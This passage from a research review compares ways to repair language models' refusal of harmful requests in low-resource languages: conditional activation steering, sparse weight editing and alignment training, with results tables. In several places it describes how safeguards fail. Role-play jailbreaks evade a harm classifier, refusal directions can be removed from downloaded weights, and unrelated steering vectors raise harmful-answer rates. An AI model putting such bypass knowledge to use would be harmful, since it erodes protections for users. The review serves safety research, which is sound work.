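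Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that CAST often misses jailbreaks because they resemble harmless prompts. Against one role-playing attack on Gemma, it blocked only 8% of attempts, compared with 6% for the model alone. A user who fools CAST's classifier gets the ordinary model, but under the method of Aziz and colleagues, that user would get a model whose refusal direction has been removed. Aziz and colleagues do not claim that their method is robust to adversarial prompts. They also report no steering results for English, where this kind of switch could weaken refusals that already work. Restricting the method to low-resource languages would limit that damage, but the system would then have to identify the language correctly, even in prompts that mix two.

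### Harmful prompts that the model still answers

After steering with 32 examples per class, the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures into those where the classifier labelled the prompt harmless and those where it labelled the prompt harmful but adding the direction did not produce a refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts not refused (%) | Share due to a wrong verdict (%) | Share where addition failed (%) |
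|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

In Gemma, the direction almost always works when the classifier classifies the prompt correctly, so a better classifier or threshold would fix most of the remaining failures. In Qwen, most failures would remain even with a perfect classifier. Llama needs both a better classifier and a more effective intervention on the prompts it flags.

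The split also varies by language within a model. For Qwen in Amharic, 77% of the remaining failures occurred because adding the direction didn't produce a refusal, whereas in Burmese 89% occurred because the classifier's verdict was wrong. More target-language examples might therefore help in Burmese but do little in Amharic. Prompts that still went unrefused tended to lie closer to the classifier's threshold than those that steering corrected, which suggests that some were borderline cases. However, this doesn't explain the many failures in which the verdict was right.

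It is unclear why the addition fails so often in Qwen. Its strength may be wrong for some languages. Aziz and colleagues had found that Qwen needs larger additions in lower-resource languages, yet they used one value for all of them. Or the addition may be strong enough to garble the replies, which would make these failures less dangerous than they appear. Running the Amharic prompts at several strengths and having Amharic speakers read the replies would show whether the addition is too weak or garbles the replies.

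### Prompts from other datasets

The classifiers for Gemma also work well on harmful prompts from MultiJail and IndoSafety, but those for Llama are much less accurate. On IndoSafety, the best classifier given one example per class reached a balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) of 0.893 for Qwen and 0.713 for Llama. The best classifier for Llama on MultiJail reached 0.765.

Aziz and colleagues then steered the models on IndoSafety's harmful prompts. The columns for steering give the percentage of prompts refused, and the last two give the percentage of all prompts that the classifier missed or that the model answered despite a correct verdict:

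| Model | No steering | Steered by verdict | Direction added to every prompt | Missed by classifier | Addition failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 68.1 | 71.5 | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 5.5 | 37.8 |

Steering only the prompts judged harmful does only two to four points worse than adding the direction to every prompt, and far better than no steering. As on PolyRefuse, Qwen and Llama often answer prompts that were correctly judged harmful. This happens most on the 1,316 prompts about sensitive local matters such as religious tension or separatism, where adding the direction failed to produce a refusal for 39.4% of prompts in Qwen and 49.8% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 3% of these prompts, so the difficulty is in producing the refusal.

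The low miss rates are less impressive than they look, because this trial had no harmless prompts. A classifier that labels everything harmful misses nothing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, so if Llama's steering used the classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.713, its accuracy on harmless prompts was about

$$2 \times 0.713 - 0.945 = 0.481$$

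It would then have labelled roughly half of harmless prompts harmful and pushed them all towards refusal. The paper doesn't say exactly which classifier it used for this trial, so the calculation gives a reason to measure false refusals but doesn't estimate how many there were.

The main trial has a related gap because its harmless prompts come from Alpaca. In *False Sense of Security*, English probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca labelled as harmful about three-quarters of the harmless prompts that kept AdvBench's style. The average false-refusal rate of 12.7% may therefore be much too low for harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. An obvious next test would use translations of XSTest, one of the English sets of such prompts on which Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested AdaSteer.

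### Speed and general ability

The method adds very little delay. When Aziz and colleagues tested it with replies of 128 tokens, it increased generation time by 0.7% for Gemma, 1.8% for Qwen and 2.2% for Llama. Their versions of CAST added 3.4% to 13.6%, and their versions of AdaSteer added 8.7% to 10.1%, though these figures depend on how well Aziz and colleagues implemented the two methods. The smaller delay is plausible because the new method computes ten numbers once per prompt and then changes the activation along one direction at one layer, whereas AdaSteer intervenes at every layer.

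To check that steering doesn't damage the models' other abilities, the researchers used Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test that covers four of the six languages. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after (%) | Gemma-2-9B, before and after (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 26.9, 27.8 | 28.9, 30.1 | 34.5, 34.4 |
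| Amharic | 26.2, 26.2 | 23.1, 23.2 | 30.3, 30.8 |
| Sinhala | 28.0, 28.2 | 27.7, 28.9 | 33.4, 33.1 |
| Yoruba | 27.9, 28.4 | 23.0, 23.0 | 25.3, 25.3 |

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Most of these scores are within a few points of that, and Gemma's in Amharic and Yoruba are below it. A model that is close to guessing has almost no accuracy to lose, so stable scores are weak evidence that steering preserves ability. Llama's results in Swahili and Sinhala are somewhat better evidence, because the model started eight or nine points above chance in those languages.

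The questions are also harmless, so the classifier should label most of them harmless and the method should mostly remove the direction. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes after the direction is added, which is a much larger change. It would be more informative to have native speakers rate ordinary written answers in these languages, particularly answers the model still gives to harmless requests that the classifier mislabels.

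## Repairing the model at run time or by changing its weights

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Amharic or Khmer could steer it while it runs or change its weights. Which works better depends on what the model lacks in that language.

The case for steering is that the model already has a mechanism for refusing, so the repair needs little data in the target language, and the developer can switch the steering off. The removal and addition experiments support the claim that this mechanism exists in many languages, and the conditional method needed at most 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each. Aziz and colleagues found that with few target-language examples, their high-resource direction usually classified prompts better than directions computed from those examples alone, so borrowing a direction does reduce the data needed.

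The case for training is that steering can't supply a distinction the model doesn't make, because even a classifier can only use differences already in the activations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that the English signal was weak for both literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture, although the two versions closely resembled each other within a language. Stilted translation therefore probably isn't the main cause of the weak signal. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that steering would fail in these languages.

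Steering also needs calibration for each model and often for each language. Without target-language examples, the conditional method helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less safe, and LSR-Anchoring made Llama-3-8B refuse nearly all harmless prompts. Steering requires access to activations, so Aziz and colleagues don't offer their method as a safeguard for closed models. Changing the weights requires internal access too, so a customer who sees only a model's replies can't use either approach without the developer's help.

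The two kinds of repair overlap more than these arguments suggest. Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer is equivalent to adding a constant to that layer's output, and a developer could store that constant with the weights. The distinction matters less than whether the change depends on the prompt and whether it helps the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Writing a safety signal into the weights

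Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, began with a form of steering and turned it into a change of weights. They worked with individual MLP neurons instead of a direction in the residual stream. They looked for "safety neurons", which were much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. A neuron qualified if the difference in its average activity was either more than two standard deviations above the layer's average difference or more than one standard deviation of the neuron's own activity. The harmless prompts were reasoning questions, so some of these neurons may respond to a prompt's style or topic rather than its harmfulness.

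Liang and colleagues first multiplied the activity of the English safety neurons by a factor greater than 1. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, but by widely varying amounts. To find out why, they identified the safety neurons in each language separately and measured the overlap between two languages as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common would have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. High-resource languages overlapped more with one another than low-resource languages did with any language. The researchers conclude that amplifying the English neurons works only in languages that already share many of them. This is plausible, but low-resource languages differ from English in many other ways that could also weaken the effect.

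Their repair, Sparse Weight Editing, changes only the weights that feed the safety neurons. Let $X_{\text{low}}$ be the inputs to a layer for harmful prompts in a lower-resource language, $W$ the weights into the safety neurons, and $Y$ the activity that the English versions of the prompts produce there. The gap to close is

$$D = Y - X_{\text{low}} W$$

The method then finds the change in weights $\Delta W$ that minimises

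$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\, \Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\, \Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when harmful prompts produce the English pattern. The second is small when the edit has little effect on harmless prompts, whose inputs are in $X_{\text{safe}}$. The third keeps the edit small. The method also limits the rank of $\Delta W$, the number of independent patterns it can contain, to avoid overfitting a small sample. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs one calculation instead of a training run.

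Suppose a layer receives the input (1, 1) for harmful Bengali prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones, and a safety neuron should be 2 units more active on the harmful ones. Adding (0, 2) to the neuron's weights raises its activity by 2 on harmful prompts and leaves it unchanged on harmless ones, so the edit needs no separate classifier. But if both kinds of prompt gave the input (1, 0), no change to this layer's weights could affect one without the other. Like steering, the edit works only if the model already represents some difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

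### Results of the edit

Liang and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. Each model answered 313 machine-translated harmful requests per language, and the classifier Qwen3Guard counted the unsafe replies. They also trained the same models with MPO, an existing method that trains a model to favour safe replies over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in its dominant language (*MPO*, 2025).

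The percentages of unsafe replies below are averages over the eight languages, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Unmodified | Edited | Trained with MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
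| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit reduced unsafe replies in every model. It did better than MPO on both Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. Using both gave the lowest rate for every model, though for Qwen2.5-1.5B this was almost no better than MPO alone.

In the two largest Qwen models, the difference between the edit and training comes mostly from Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B gave 60 unsafe replies in Bengali after the edit and 25 after MPO, but 65 and 59 in the other seven languages combined. For Qwen2.5-3B, the edit did much worse than MPO in Bengali (112 unsafe replies against 67) but slightly better in the other languages (112 against 120). This would make sense if the edit works well where a safety signal already exists and training can also strengthen a weak one. But the edit did better than MPO in Bengali on both Llama models,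 so this explanation doesn't hold for every model.

The improvement did not extend to Hebrew, where unsafe replies rose after the edit from 109 to 115 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 39 to 46 in Llama-3.2-3B. Increases this small could be due to chance, but they give no sign of a benefit. MPO raised the count in the smaller model further, to 135.

Liang and colleagues counted unsafe replies but not refusals of harmless requests, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They also tested general ability with school mathematics problems and a multilingual version of MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed, from 32.0% to 31.6% in mathematics and from 49.4% to 49.2% on MMLU. Some smaller models lost more. Qwen2-0.5B fell from 7.8% to 5.3% in mathematics, about a third of its score, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on MMLU.

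Further tests on Llama-3.2-1B show which parts of the method matter. Removing the harmless anchor prompts left the unsafe rate near 17% but lowered the mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0%. The choice of neurons matters less. Neurons chosen with a trained probe gave an unsafe rate of 14.9%, compared with 17.5% for the researchers' own selection. Changing the rank limit between 4 and 512 made little difference, so a few independent patterns apparently account for most of the improvement, though refusal itself may have more dimensions.

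### Training the languages to align

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to represent the same prompt similarly in every language. They combined ordinary safety training in one language with an extra loss, a quantity that training is designed to reduce. The extra loss requires translations of the training prompts but no example replies in the other languages.

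For each prompt, the method reads the activation at the last token in every language, applies a learned linear map and scales the results to length one. It puts these vectors in a matrix and computes the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. With $\sigma_1$ the largest and $\tau$ a fixed setting, the loss for one prompt is

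$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

For two languages whose vectors have a cosine of $c \ge 0$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. Both are 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, and they are about 1.41 and 0 if the vectors are parallel. Reducing the loss therefore pulls translations of a prompt towards a common direction. In effect, this training encourages the alignment between languages that steering with an English direction relies on.

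The researchers tested the loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The table gives the percentage of replies that were safe for some of their ten languages:

| Model and language | Unmodified | DPO | DPO with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
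| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Pashto | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Kurdish | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |

DPO alone did little for Swahili or Kurdish, while adding the extra loss brought both close to English. Averaged over all ten languages, the share of safe responses rose from 59.6% to 95.9% in Qwen and from 81.8% to 96.8% in Gemma. This is strong evidence that training can repair languages in which a model starts out almost entirely unsafe. But the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and the extra loss used all ten languages. The figures also don't show how many harmless requests the trained models refuse.

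Training with example replies in every language needs more data. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The training set has 2,889 examples per language, 34,668 in all. They used DPO to train Llama models from which other developers had already removed refusal.

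Training on English examples alone cut the average rate of harmful answers from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter one, so the effect of training in one language can also spread to others. In the larger model, though, the rate remained at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and training on all 12 languages reduced the average to 0.5%. The paper concludes that English alone isn't enough, but in the smaller model English alone did slightly better (2.5%) than all 12 languages (3.5%). None of the 12 has as little text as Yoruba or Tajik, where transfer from English would probably be harder.

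A shared mechanism also lets damage in one language spread to others. With refusal removed, the larger model gave harmful answers to between 50% and 89% of requests in each of the 12 languages.

### No direct comparison for refusal

None of these studies compares steering at run time with training for refusal on the same models and prompts. Aziz and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of steering. Liang and colleagues came closer by comparing training with a weight edit, but they didn't include their neuron amplification in that comparison.

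Results from different test sets can't fill this gap. The 95.9% of safe replies that Bu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B isn't comparable with the much lower refusal rates after steering, because the languages, prompts, judges and outcomes all differ. Two tests can give different results even when the model, language and training method are nominally the same. After MPO training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 23% of harmful Bengali prompts in the test by Bu and colleagues, but to only 8% in the test by Liang and colleagues. Without MPO training, the rates also differed, at 47% and 31%.

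A fair test would use the same target-language prompts for steering and training, then measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. It should also test instructing the model to refuse harmful requests in any language, since that takes almost no effort.

### Side effects

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) directly compares prompting, steering and training on another task, answering questions with several acceptable answers, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. A model may favour one answer in English and another in Bulgarian. Manev tried three ways to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian: an instruction to take the perspective of someone from the corresponding country, a steering vector, and a small set of extra weights trained with DPO.

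Steering, the DPO weights and the instruction all usually moved the answers in the intended direction. They differed more on ordinary facts that needed no correction, where steering disturbed the answers most and the other two changed them very little. In one setting, the Bulgarian steering vector made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, while the Spanish vector made them worse for 234 and better for 58.

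Steering also took the most tuning. Manev searched all 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best settings differed between languages. This supports the objection about calibration, though he tested only one model, and on facts rather than refusal. He also steered every prompt, and conditional steering might disturb ordinary answers less. However, the version by Aziz and colleagues still alters prompts it classifies as harmless, because it removes the refusal direction from them.

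A second kind of side effect comes from steering for purposes other than safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed one vector to make models more willing to answer harmless requests and another to make them reply in JSON, a structured data format. They then gave the steered models harmful English requests. The willingness vector raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, which isn't very surprising because the researchers made it by reversing a refusal direction. The JSON vector is more informative because it was meant only to change the format, yet it raised the rate in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

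The researchers suggest that these vectors make harmful prompts look more harmless inside the model. If a model judges harm by the score $w^{\top} h$, adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score to

$$w^{\top}(h + \alpha v) = w^{\top} h + \alpha\, w^{\top} v$$

A vector for JSON lowers the score if it points even partly against $w$. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from one late layer, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the boundary after steering for willingness, and 58.2% after steering for JSON. The plotting method distorts distances, so the rise in harmful answers is better evidence than these percentages.

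Xiong and colleagues tested only English. The risk may be greater in languages where harmful prompts already score lower, because a smaller push would take them below the refusal threshold. A developer who had repaired refusal in Khmer and later added a JSON vector would need to test refusal in Khmer again. Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. Earlier work they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal.

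### Practical differences

The methods make different demands on a developer:

| | Conditional steering | Sparse Weight Editing | Training with the alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations whenever the model runs | Weights, and activations for one calculation | Weights and activations during training |
| Target-language data | None, or 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts | Translated prompts, no replies | Translated training prompts, no replies |
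| Cost | Small calculation, then replies 0.7–2.2% slower | One calculation, no later delay | A training run, no later delay |
| Reversibility | Switch it off, even for a single prompt | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |
| Persistence | Only in software that applies it | In every copy of the edited weights | In every copy of the trained weights |

Developers who keep the old weights can undo an edit or a training run, so reversibility is a smaller advantage for steering than it may seem. Steering's practical benefit is that a developer can turn it on for Khmer and leave English alone, whereas a weight change affects every language unless the method prevents it.

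A lasting repair matters most for models that people download and run themselves. A repair in the weights works in ordinary software, whereas a steering vector protects only those who install it. Users are therefore less likely to leave out a weight repair by accident, but anyone who has the weights can still deliberately remove the refusal direction.

### Choosing a repair for one language

Aziz and colleagues recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before deciding how to fix its refusals. They didn't test training as a repair, so it is still unknown how well that test predicts which repair will work, but the evidence supports a reasonable order of tests.

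A developer would first measure refusal of harmful and harmless prompts, with speakers of the language reading some of the replies. The next step is to compute the AUC along the high-resource direction, using harmful and harmless prompts that match in style and topic. Finally, the developer would add the direction at several strengths and count refusals of both kinds of prompt again. Here are three invented languages in which a model refuses 30% of harmful requests:

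| Language | AUC | Harmful refused after addition (%) | Harmless refused after addition (%) | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 90 | 12 | Conditional steering |
| B | 0.70 | 90 | 71 | Weight edit or training, depending on a probe |
| C | 0.96 | 45 | 1 | Training, if other steering settings fail |

The results for A and B assume that harmful and harmless prompts have bell-shaped scores with equal spread. In language A, an AUC of 0.96 means the harmful and harmless averages are about 2.48 standard deviations apart. The model refuses 30% of harmful prompts, so its threshold is 0.52 standard deviations above the harmful average. To refuse 90%, the scores must shift up by 1.81, which leaves the harmless average 2.48 + 0.52 − 1.81 = 1.19 below the threshold. The model then refuses about 12% of harmless prompts. In language B, the averages are only 0.74 apart, so the same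 shift moves the harmless average to 0.55 above the threshold, and the model refuses about 71% of harmless prompts.

Language A already has a usable signal, and a classifier that uses more than one direction might reduce the false refusals further. A real example is Gemma-2-9B in Burmese, where conditional steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 54.9% to 85.1% and false refusals only from 3.8% to 5.8%.

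Language B needs one more test, a probe trained on matched prompts in the language itself. If the probe has an AUC of 0.95, the model represents harm, but along a different direction from the high-resource one. Sparse Weight Editing suits this case because it can connect a difference in the layer's inputs to the English safety neurons. If the probe also scores about 0.70, the model has little harm signal for steering or editing to use, and it probably needs training that improves both its understanding of the language and its refusals. The results in *Minionese* suggest that Guaraní may be such a case.

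In language C, the model separates the prompts well, but strengthening the signal doesn't make it refuse more. The developer should first try other layers and strengths, and check that the addition isn't garbling the replies. If refusal stays low, training on refusals in that language is the better choice, because the problem lies after the point where the model represents harm. Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic looks most like this. Bu and colleagues didn't train it in Amharic, but they improved it greatly in Swahili, which is a good reason to try.
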